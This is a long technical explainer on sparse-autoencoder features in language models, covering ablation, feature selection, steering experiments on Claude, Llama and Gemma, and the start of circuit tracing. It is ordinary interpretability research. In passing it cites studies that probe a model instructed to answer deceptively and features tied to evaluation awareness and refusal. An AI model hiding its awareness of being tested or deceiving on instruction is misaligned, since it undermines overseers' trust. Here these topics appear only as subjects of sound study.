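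A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Ablating either one would also affect other places, so the experiment would be less specific than the original.

Wide dictionaries have a different problem, called feature splitting. Anthropic's smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Removing one of those eleven is therefore a much smaller intervention than removing the smallest SAE's single feature. Lieberum and colleagues add that wide SAEs may use some of their capacity for frequent combinations of features they already have. Google's model card for *Gemma Scope 2* recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most work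 with its SAEs.

### Base models, chat models and chat text

The features an SAE learns depend on the model that produced the activations and the text that model was processing. Anthropic trained its SAEs on activations from the chat version of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the text contained no conversations in Claude's format. The SAEs still learned features relevant to chat. One feature that responded to dialogue and assistants in ordinary text was also active in Claude's conversations, and clamping it to minus two times its maximum activation made Claude answer more like a human.

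It's less clear whether an SAE from a base model is adequate for the chat version. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies, then replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. SAEs trained on the base model increased the prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap was larger in the share of variance left unexplained. The researchers speculate that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

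Those new features could be the ones an experimenter wants to remove. Refusing a request or recognising a test may depend on a feature that barely affects the average loss. A base-model SAE would leave that feature in its reconstruction error, and subtracting the SAE's own features wouldn't remove it. A null result therefore doesn't show that the chat model lacks the mechanism.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base-model SAEs on the chat models' replies to real users' prompts. This makes the two versions directly comparable, so a researcher can check whether a result depends on using the chat-trained SAEs. The options for Qwen3-8B are more limited. Qwen-Scope covers all 36 layers, but only of the base model, while the suite from He and colleagues is for the chat model but stops at layer 8.

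### One layer or every layer

Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there, and chose the residual stream partly because it takes less compute to work with than an MLP. The residual stream also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so it can contain a whole feature that several layers each produce in part. But on some prompts, the important features at the middle layer represented only the input words or the upcoming output, and the researchers suspected that most of the relevant computation happened at other layers.

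A suite that covers every layer lets an experimenter look for the layer where a concept first appears, remove the concept at several layers, or trace how one feature affects another. SAEs alone aren't enough for some of these experiments, and researchers who repeat Anthropic's circuit tracing use transcoders instead. An experiment on a rare concept may work only with a very wide dictionary, which would take a lot of compute to train for every layer. As a compromise, Gemma Scope 2 offers its widest SAEs at only four depths.

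The closest match to Anthropic's setup in the table is probably the million-feature SAE at layer 31 of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. It reads the residual stream halfway through the model, and its dictionary is about the size of Anthropic's smallest. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B was trained on a larger model, but at layer 50 of 80, so using it changes the relative depth as well as the model.

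SAEs in the same suite also differ in quality. When He and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen3-1.7B with SAE reconstructions, the model kept most of its performance at the first two layers, did much worse at the next few, and then gradually improved at deeper ones. If ablating a concept has a weak effect at layer 3 and a strong effect at layer 20, the difference may therefore come from the quality of the SAEs rather than from where the model uses the concept.

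### Loading an SAE and changing a feature

Neuronpedia is the easiest place to start because it requires no code. Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by description, or enter a text and see which ones activate. They can then steer a hosted model with the ones they choose. The SAE name "15-qwenscope-res-64k" on its *qwen3.5-9b* page, for example, gives the layer, suite, site and width.

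A controlled ablation usually requires code. SAELens is a Python library that downloads SAEs and works with any model in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning framework. Users can combine it with Hugging Face's Transformers library or with nnsight, a tool for reading and changing activations while a model runs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Load the SAE and the exact model it was made for.
2. Run the prompt and read the activation h at the SAE's hook point, the place in the model whose activations it learned to reconstruct.
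3. Encode h to get the feature strengths.
4. Compute the new activation, such as h − f₁d₁, and write it back at the same point.
5. Let the later layers run, and repeat the edit for each new token if the ablation should continue during the answer.

SAELens also has a single call that encodes and decodes. It returns the reconstruction ĥ, so writing ĥ back into the model produces a spliced reconstruction instead of plain subtraction.

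### Errors that give no warning

An SAE will accept any activation with the right number of entries. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have 4,096 entries in the residual stream, so an SAE trained on one will run on the other without an error message but return meaningless features.

Within one model, every layer's residual stream has the same length, so a wrong layer number can also go unnoticed. The Qwen-Scope report numbers the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 1 to 48, but Qwen's model card numbers them from 0 to 47. A wrong hook point within the right layer can go unnoticed for the same reason. For example, Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs read the output after a normalisation step, and the activation just before that step has the same length.

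Documentation can also be wrong. Google's card for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B describes one folder as belonging to the 270M base model. The card's sample code requests layer 12 from that folder, although the technical paper lists layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the 4B model.

Even with the right model, the way it is loaded can change the activations an SAE receives. According to SAELens, the default loading function in TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, processes the model in a way that may break an SAE. SAELens recommends using `from_pretrained_no_processing` instead.

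Some SAEs also require the user to rescale activations first. Suppose an SAE takes activations divided by 10, and the model produces (30, 40). The user should give the SAE (3, 4), as in the earlier example, where feature 1 has strength 2. In the model's own units, the feature contributes 20. A user who forgets to scale the edit back up subtracts 2 instead of 20, which removes only a tenth of the feature, and may conclude that the feature is unimportant.

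The steps needed to use a pretrained SAE vary by suite. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the released weights of both Gemma Scope suites and Llama Scope work directly. With OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the user must subtract the mean of the activation's entries, normalise the result and subtract the decoder's constant. In one case, a researcher loaded someone else's SAE and got a high L0 and poor reconstructions because the new code subtracted the decoder's constant before encoding and the original code did not. Compensating for the subtraction gave reasonable results.

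The first token causes problems even when everything is loaded correctly. In the Hugging Face post *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi applied a Gemma Scope SAE from the base model to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE's published L0 was 68. On the first token, 5,245 features, almost a third of the dictionary, had strengths above 1, while the next tokens mostly had between 60 and 150 such features. Lieberum and colleagues had excluded the start-of-text token from training, and activations there are often abnormally large. An ablation that includes this position may subtract a large vector unrelated to the concept, so skipping the position is safer.

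Measuring L0 and reconstruction error on ordinary text, excluding the first token, and comparing them with the published values would reveal many of these mistakes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports these measurements for two Gemma Scope SAEs with nominal L0 values of 36 and 70. On Wikipedia text, their measured L0 values were 38.3 and 76.1, and they left about 23% and 19% of the variance unexplained.

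## How are the features to remove chosen, and does the choice predict the effect?

An ablation tests only the features the experimenter picked. Even a narrow pretrained SAE has about 16,000 features, so an experiment can fail because the experimenter removed the wrong ones.

The obvious choice is to remove the features that fire most strongly, but Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that this is a poor guide. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer "Sacramento", the model has to get from the player to California and from there to its capital. The researchers looked for features that represented these intermediate steps, using a form of attribution patching. For each active feature, they calculated

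attribution = f (∇m · d)

Here f is the feature's strength, d is its decoder direction, and m is the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer. The result estimates how much m would fall if the feature were zero. Usually they used this estimate to shortlist features and ablated only those. In their worked examples they ablated every active feature, and the correlation between the estimates and the real effects was 0.8.

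The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a slightly different order. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th.

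When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, while those for Bryant and the Lakers still ranked highest. This suggests that attribution had identified features the answer depended on, not just features related to the general topic. But the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With some other choices of wrong answer, both attribution and ablation identified features broadly related to trivia or geography.

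### Six ways to choose

The easiest method is to search the labels, although, as noted earlier, a label doesn't establish what a feature does.

Another way to choose features is to run a prompt and list the most active ones. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in Claude's largest SAE included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. On many prompts, the most active features respond to syntax or punctuation.

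Experimenters can choose features by contrasting prompts. They keep features that fire on prompts containing the concept but not on similar prompts without it, as researchers did when studying evaluation awareness in Gemma 3. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranks features by how much more often they fire on task prompts than on neutral ones and keeps the top 300. It then clamps each one and discards those that barely change the model's output probabilities.

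A linear probe predicts a label, such as true or false, from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, w · h. Experimenters can train a probe for the concept and choose the features whose directions d are closest to the probe's, meaning those with the largest w · d.

Gradient attribution, the method used on Claude, requires a numerical outcome. For open-ended behaviour, the experimenter has to find a numerical proxy, such as the difference between the logit of a typical first word of a refusal and that of a typical first word of a helpful answer.

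The last method, which requires no prompts, is to read the feature's weights. Multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores shows which tokens the feature directly promotes.

Labels, activations, contrasts and probes show when a feature fires or what it resembles, but only gradients and weights reflect how the model can use it afterwards.

### Why a feature can predict the output without affecting it

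Suppose an activation is (1, 1) when a statement is true and (0, 0) when it is false, and features 1 and 2 are its first and second entries. Each feature distinguishes true statements from false ones perfectly. The model's score for answering "True" is 1 on true statements and 0 on false ones, so each feature also predicts the output perfectly.

Many different computations in the later layers would fit these observations. Here are three of them, with the effect of removing feature 1 on a true statement, which changes the activation from (1, 1) to (0, 1):

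| Score computed by the later layers | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 2h₂ − h₁ | 1 | 2 |

Removing the feature could eliminate the score, leave it unchanged or double it. Ordinary prompts can't show which, however many are run, because the two entries always match until the experimenter intervenes. The feature may track the score without controlling it, as a speedometer needle does a car's speed.

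Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit moves activations along a direction in which they don't vary across the observed prompts, statistics from those prompts alone can't determine the size or even the sign of its effect. The gradient can help because it comes from the model itself. If the score is h₂, the gradient is (0, 1) and feature 1's attribution is zero.

A feature can also affect the output without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". An SAE trained for the study had features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for its name by about 0.7 logits, while the right answer's average lead was 3.7. The model still got 98% of prompts right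 with fifteen of these features removed at once. The fifteen accounted for only 31% of the activation's variance, so the rest of the activation may have carried enough information about the names. More selective features tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56).

### Discovery scores and real ablations

Guo and colleagues tested how often the predicted and actual effects of ablating a feature differ in pretrained SAEs. They used eleven tasks, including facts, antonyms and arithmetic, on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how important each feature is for predicting the probability of the right answer, allowing for correlations between features. They then compared two predictions of each ablation's effect, one from a linear probe that read the feature's direction at the last token of the prompt and the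 other from the gradient attribution.

The probe predicted little or no change for 37% of the selected feature-task pairs on GPT-2, 30% on Gemma-2-2B and 29% on Gemma-2-9B, even though the attribution for these pairs was not negligible. This happened for only one of 23 pairs on Llama. In nearly all of these cases, the feature never fired at the last token, the only position the probe used.

That fault is easy to fix. When the researchers averaged over all positions, it affected at most 2% of pairs. But the averaged probes still typically overstated the attribution by a factor of 3 to 18, depending on the model and the type of average, and had the opposite sign for 16% to 54% of pairs.

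The attributions also matched the results of real ablations much more closely than the last-token probe did. In cases where the ablation had an effect, the attributions had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored lower partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

On the earlier prompt about Turkey, removing the feature that FDFI ranked first raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that removal changed the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example as an illustration after seeing the overall results.

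A broader comparison used six methods to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated each set on prompts that had not been used to choose features by attribution. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the difference between class averages in 24 combinations, and larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23. The advantage over FDFI is uncertain, and FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B.

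Attribution had an advantage in this test because it chose sets to maximize the change in the answer's log-probability, which is also how the researchers scored all the sets. The result shows that attribution finds features with large effects, but those features may not represent the concept under study. A feature required for any fluent answer could also rank highly.

When the researchers steered by five times a feature's maximum activation, similar to the strength used in some of Anthropic's experiments on Claude, the attribution was wrong by more than half for most of the features FDFI selected.

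### Features close to a probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features closest to a probe are the ones a model uses. They told the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. A probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They ranked the features of a Gemma Scope SAE twice, once by closeness to the probe and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

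They then subtracted sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, including feature strength | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest to the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The random sets matched the others only in number of features, so they are a weak control, and the difference between the other sets is more informative. Removing the features closest to the probe took away 13.9% of the activation's length but flipped only half as many answers as removing the features high in both rankings, which took away 5.7%.

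The poor result for gradients doesn't contradict the findings on Claude or those of Guo and colleagues, who multiplied the gradient by the feature's strength. Tiwari and colleagues used the gradient alone, so a feature that hardly fires could rank highly even though removing it would do nothing. Ranking features by their closeness to the probe has the same weakness. Once Tiwari and colleagues took feature strength into account, removing 16 features chosen using the probe flipped almost as many answers as projecting out the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. Their study covers only one model, layer, SAE and task.

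Removing more features didn't always increase the effect. As the researchers removed more of the features that were high in both rankings, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126, because removing the lower-ranked ones reversed some of the flips.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found a related problem in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* when they steered Gemma-2-2B with the top 100 features from several statistical rankings. Replacing the lower half of a set with features chosen at random from those ranked 50th to 150th sometimes improved the results. They suggest this is partly because feature splitting can spread one concept over several features, only some of which score highly. Adding features with similar decoder directions helped, but by at most 4.5 percentage points.

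### Reading the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features whose weights promote a coherent group of tokens. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages. About a quarter of that model's features met their criteria, averaged over the layers.

They tested up to 100 of these features at each of eight layers. For each, they took the text that activates the feature most strongly, removed the feature where it peaked, and measured the change in the logit of the token it promotes most. The median change ranged from 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40. As a control, they removed a feature that was active at the same position but had failed the criteria, which changed the logit by 0.02 to 0.05. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 92% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Results on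 Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

This comparison favours the coherent features. They were at their most active, while the controls only had to be active, and the measured token was one that the coherent feature promotes. The choice of token doesn't explain all of the gap, because the coherent features also changed the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary much more. The difference in activation strength might still explain a lot of it.

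Weights can also be a poor guide to a feature's effect when many layers remain between the feature and the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that fires on "primary" and whose weights also point to "primary". Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature at layer 22 whose weights point to "hair" made the model write coherently about hair.

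They therefore recommend quickly testing each feature by amplifying it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checking whether the tokens its weights point to become more likely. Discarding features that failed this test roughly doubled how often those tokens appeared in steered text. However, the test would miss features that work mainly by directing attention in the next layer. Liu and Deng also found such features in both Gemma and Llama.

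### Choosing features from a downloaded SAE

None of these studies tests a complete selection procedure, but together they support the following one:

1. Choose the outcome first, such as the logit difference between two answers, and set aside some prompts for the final test.
2. Use contrasting prompts to list candidates, and record every token position where each one fires.
3. Rank the candidates by f (∇m · d), adding the values over all positions except the first and keeping their signs.
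4. Read the labels and the strongest activating texts to exclude features unrelated to the concept. Look for features with similar decoder directions that the ranking may have missed.
5. On the reserved prompts, ablate the features one at a time and then in sets of increasing size, with matched controls.
6. If nothing changes, train a probe for the concept and project out its direction. If that does change the outcome, the selection or the SAE has probably missed something that the model uses.

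## Does turning a single feature up or down work on Llama as it did on Claude?

Turning a single feature up or down works on Llama, but only within a narrow range of strengths. Researchers have made Llama 3.1 8B write about coffee, grief or the Eiffel Tower by amplifying one SAE feature. But when one of these researchers tried the multiples Anthropic reported for Claude, Llama produced nonsense.

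### Clamping in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues clamped one feature at a time, at every token position, and kept the reconstruction error. They set the strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum on the SAE's training text, usually from −10 to 10. At around ±100, Claude's output typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely.

One feature fired on transit infrastructure such as trains, tunnels and bridges. Claude normally answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store. With the feature clamped to five times its maximum activation, Claude answered "Walk across the bridge". With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to ten times its maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

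Another feature fired on bugs in code. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made Claude invent an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. In one case Claude also rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on details of the prompt.

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not retrained the model or added a hidden instruction to the prompt.

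These examples show that the features can influence Claude's output, but not how often they do so as intended. Templeton and colleagues informally compared feature steering with steering along the difference between average activations on a few texts with the concept and a few without it. They used seven cases, which they had picked because feature steering had succeeded in them. The two methods worked equally well in two cases, and only the SAE feature worked in the other five.

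They suspect they needed such high strengths because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, and they changed only one. If so, the strength required should depend on how finely an SAE divides a concept.

### The Eiffel Tower on Llama

A researcher in Paris tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The SAEs came from another project and covered seven of the model's 32 layers. At layer 15, near the middle, only feature 21576 clearly represented the tower. Its maximum activation was 4.77, so Anthropic's range of five to ten times the maximum would correspond to strengths of about 24 to 48.

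Strengths above 20 nearly always produced gibberish, and below that the right strength depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11.

The researcher then tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as a judge. The judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the Eiffel Tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

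score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A reply that gets 2, 2 and 1 points on the three criteria scores 1.5 overall, but a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. A fluent reply that ignores the tower therefore can't score well, and neither can a string of "Eiffel Eiffel Eiffel".

At low strengths the replies hardly changed. As strength increased, they began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. At still higher strengths the replies no longer mentioned the tower, because the model wrote only repeated fragments such as "E E E". The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer.

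### The mismatch in scale

The length of an activation, written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On the opening lines of *Moby Dick*, Llama's activations had a length roughly equal to the layer number, for example about 15 at layer 15. If the decoder direction has length 1, steering at strength s adds a vector of length s, so s/‖h‖ is the size of the edit relative to the original activation.

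The edit also turns the activation towards the feature. If the added vector is at right angles to h, the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations is

‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + s²)

A cosine of 1 means that the direction hasn't changed, and 0 means that it has turned by a right angle. The direction matters because Llama rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, which removes most differences in length. For the Eiffel Tower feature, the numbers are approximately:

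| Strength | Multiple of maximum activation | Ratio to activation length | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 7.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| 48 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.30 |

At ten times the maximum, the added vector is more than three times as long as the activation it modifies. Later layers then receive mostly information about the Eiffel Tower and little about the question or the sentence so far, so it's not surprising that the text becomes incoherent.

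It is unclear why Claude could be steered at ten times a feature's maximum when Llama works best at a much lower multiple. Suppose Claude also works best when the added vector is half as long as the activation. Ten times the maximum would give that length if the Golden Gate feature's maximum were 5% of the activation's length, compared with 32% for the Eiffel Tower feature. Anthropic's largest SAE could plausibly have such weak features, because it split concepts finely and its training penalty lowered their strengths. Alternatively, Claude may still work with larger edits.

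Outsiders can't tell which is true, because Anthropic has not published D, the number of entries in each of Claude's activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues rescaled these vectors so that their average squared length equalled D, which made a typical vector about √D long.

Multiples of a feature's maximum can also be misleading within one model. In another set of Llama SAEs, Ronge and colleagues found a layer 20 feature, labelled as financial information, that reached a strength of 156 only on the start-of-text token. Five times that would be 780, roughly 40 times the length of an ordinary activation at that layer.

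### Clamping, several features and a plain instruction

The researcher in Paris compared steering at the best strength with a system prompt that told the unaltered model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply. On 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model averaged 1.55 for fluency. Overall, steering scored 0.44 and the system prompt scored 1.67.

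The harmonic mean of the steered model's three averages would be about 1.0. The actual score is much lower because the harmonic mean was calculated for each reply and then averaged, and many replies failed completely on at least one criterion. The feature therefore produced an Eiffel Tower model that did quite well on some prompts and failed on others, rather than one that was mediocre on all of them.

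The first version added a fixed amount to each activation. Clamping instead made the tower appear more often without reducing the other scores. Perhaps the model had been counteracting the added vector and clamping cancelled that effect, but the researcher did not test this. On Gemma 2, adding did better than clamping in the benchmark described below, so neither method is clearly better in general.

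Fluency improved when the researcher made sampling less random and penalised repeated tokens. These changes reduce repetition whatever its cause, so the improvement isn't evidence that the feature became more precise.

The researcher also found 19 Eiffel Tower features across the seven layers and tried steering with two, then eight, of those in the middle layers. An automated search chose a separate strength for each feature. Fluency and instruction-following improved, but the model mentioned the tower slightly less often, and the overall gain was marginal. The features may have been redundant, or noisy scores from the judge may have kept the search from finding the best combination. Steering still worked much less well than the system prompt.

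### Coffee, tea and coffins

To test Anthropic's claims more broadly, Ronge and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope SAEs for all 32 layers. They first reproduced the basic results with a coffee feature at layer 18. The feature fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. The unaltered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and amplifying the feature changed the completion to coffee. Suppressing it stopped the model from continuing a sentence about a Brazilian crop with "Arabica coffee".

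Three more abstract features, for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists, also worked. When the researchers amplified the sadness feature, the best thing that had ever happened to the narrator became "the day I lost my sight".

They describe their steering coefficient both as a multiplier on the SAE's output and as a number that multiplies the feature's vector. They probably used the second, because the first would leave an inactive feature at zero, while the second can introduce it. If so, their coefficients are absolute strengths like those in the table above, not multiples of a maximum as in the Claude work.

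The same coefficient had very different effects at different layers. Three features, at layers 6, 19 and 29, all had the label "references to coffee". When the researchers amplified each one on the prompt about a favourite drink, the results were as follows:

| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | "Coffee" over and over | Fluent text about coffee | Margarita |
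| 10 | Disconnected words | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Fragments of words | Disconnected words | Fluent text about coffee |
| 50 | Fragments in several scripts | Disconnected words | Repeated fragments |

Differences in activation length may explain part of this pattern. If activation length roughly equals the layer number here too, coffee became the favourite drink at fairly similar ratios of coefficient to activation length (about 0.26 at layer 19 and 0.34 at layer 29), even though the coefficient doubled from 5 to 10. But the feature at layer 18 needed a coefficient of only 2, a ratio of about 0.11, so features also differ in how effective they are. Layer 6 was more fragile than the others, consistent with the researchers' general finding that steering early layers tends to produce chaotic text.

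Changing a feature's strength could also change the subject of the output. A tennis feature changed the favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. A feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths, and never to a pigeon. The published examples are single continuations of up to 70 tokens, so some of these changes may be due to chance, though that is less likely for the robin because it appeared each time.

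A feature's label was often a poor guide to what turning it up or down would do. The layer 29 feature described earlier fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Amplifying it after "My favorite drink is" gave fluent text about coffee, presumably because coffins make little sense there, so a demonstration using only that prompt would have seemed to confirm the label. Suppressing the feature in a sentence about a funeral revealed the mistake. A "Morocco" feature changed Algeria to Morocco in one prompt but made the model write "morning" repeatedly in another.

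Context also affected when features fired. One feature, labelled as references to wine and coffee, didn't fire on "coffee" alone but did after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison".

Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels, five of them at layer 18. To test whether the labels distinguished these five, they wrote ten terms to suit each one, such as "latte art" for the feature about café culture. The intended feature responded most strongly to its own list in only two of the five cases. When steered at a coefficient of 10, three of the features produced coffee, one produced wine and one drifted into describing tea. Someone who searched for "coffee" and picked one of the last two might conclude that steering doesn't work.

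The researchers chose many of these examples to expose problems, so they don't show how common such failures are.

### A larger test on Gemma

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured steering on a much larger scale. It tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from the labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions were used to choose the strength and the other five to evaluate it. A language model judged the replies on the three criteria later used in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

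| Method | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The SAE features did worse than a method that uses the difference between average activations with and without the concept. But that method learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE method depended on accurate automatic labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and that this explains at least part of the poor result.

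Using labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept more reliably may therefore be no better at making the model produce it.

Arad and colleagues responded that researchers should choose features by their effect on the output, using the quick test described earlier. Features that only fired on the tokens their weights point to steered the model relatively poorly, even when they looked relevant. This evidence comes from single features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 models.

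Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the features of Gemma 2 9B. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that fired often in posts with a given tag. They kept at most the 50 best matches per forum and clamped each feature at the strength that worked best for it. On several forums, the results came close to the LoRA score from the original benchmark but stayed below prompting.

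This result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the two studies chose features differently. Wu and colleagues took a random sample of labelled features and tested whether steering with each one could produce the concept in its label. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched some tag. An SAE can contain many good steering features and still fail on most of the concepts a user might want.

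Leaving out the test of each feature's effect on the output changed the results only modestly. Clearer labels also raised the scores for prompting, so some of the improvement came from easier concepts. But the selected features steered better than random ones even with their original labels, which suggests that selection also helped.

### What could explain the gap with Claude?

Of the possible explanations, feature choice has the most direct support, at least for the low scores on Gemma. It doesn't fully explain the Eiffel Tower result, because that feature fired unambiguously on the tower and steering with it still worked much less well than a system prompt.

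Different standards explain another part of the difference. Nobody published scores for Golden Gate Claude's fluency or obedience, and a model that brings up a bridge in reply to most questions might score poorly on obedience. Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that features have the expected effect, not that steering is the best way to control a model. Comparing steering with a system prompt is a fair test of control, but the prompt's success doesn't show whether the feature works.

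Anthropic also selected its demonstrations, which could make steering look more dependable than it is. Selection is a less convincing explanation for the mismatch in scale. Ronge and colleagues report that in Anthropic's later study of 29 features, strengths of up to five times the maximum did not significantly reduce Claude's score on a general knowledge test. Llama was already incoherent at five times the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum. Ronge and colleagues object that some of the 29 features may have done too little to affect Claude's abilities, which would also fit the idea that five times the maximum was a small edit in Claude.

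The effect of model size on steering has been tested only weakly. SAE steering scored about 0.16 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.17 on Gemma 2 9B, while prompting scored 0.71 and 1.07. The larger model followed instructions better but was hardly any easier to steer with SAE features. These results don't rule out that a much larger model would be easier to steer.

None of these studies isolates the effect of dictionary size. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with about 131,000 features, but they also changed the labels, the selection method and the layers. Gemma Scope allows a cleaner test because it includes SAEs of different widths for the same layer. An experimenter could clamp the same concept in each and record both the multiple of the maximum and the ratio to activation length. If wider SAEs needed higher multiples but similar ratios, Anthropic's large dictionary would be a good explanation for its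 high multiples.

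## Do Anthropic's circuit-tracing results hold on open models?

The simpler circuit-tracing results hold on open models. When Gemma-2-2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses features for Texas as an intermediate step to "Austin", as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Claude chose rhymes before writing the lines that ended in them, but researchers have found little sign of this in small open models.

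### Building an attribution graph

Circuit tracing is a way to find how features influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. At the third layer, for example, the reconstructed MLP output is

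ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

Here a₁ lists the strengths of the features at layer 1, and W₁→₃ contains the vectors that those features add at layer 3. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, and about 235 of them were active on an average token.

The second step builds a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs. Small errors accumulate from layer to layer, so this model often behaves differently from the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

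The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They add the transcoder's error at each layer back as a constant, and they hold constant the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on earlier ones. The corrected model exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt, and the direct effects between its features are linear.

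This makes it possible to compute the third step, the attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A = a_s · w

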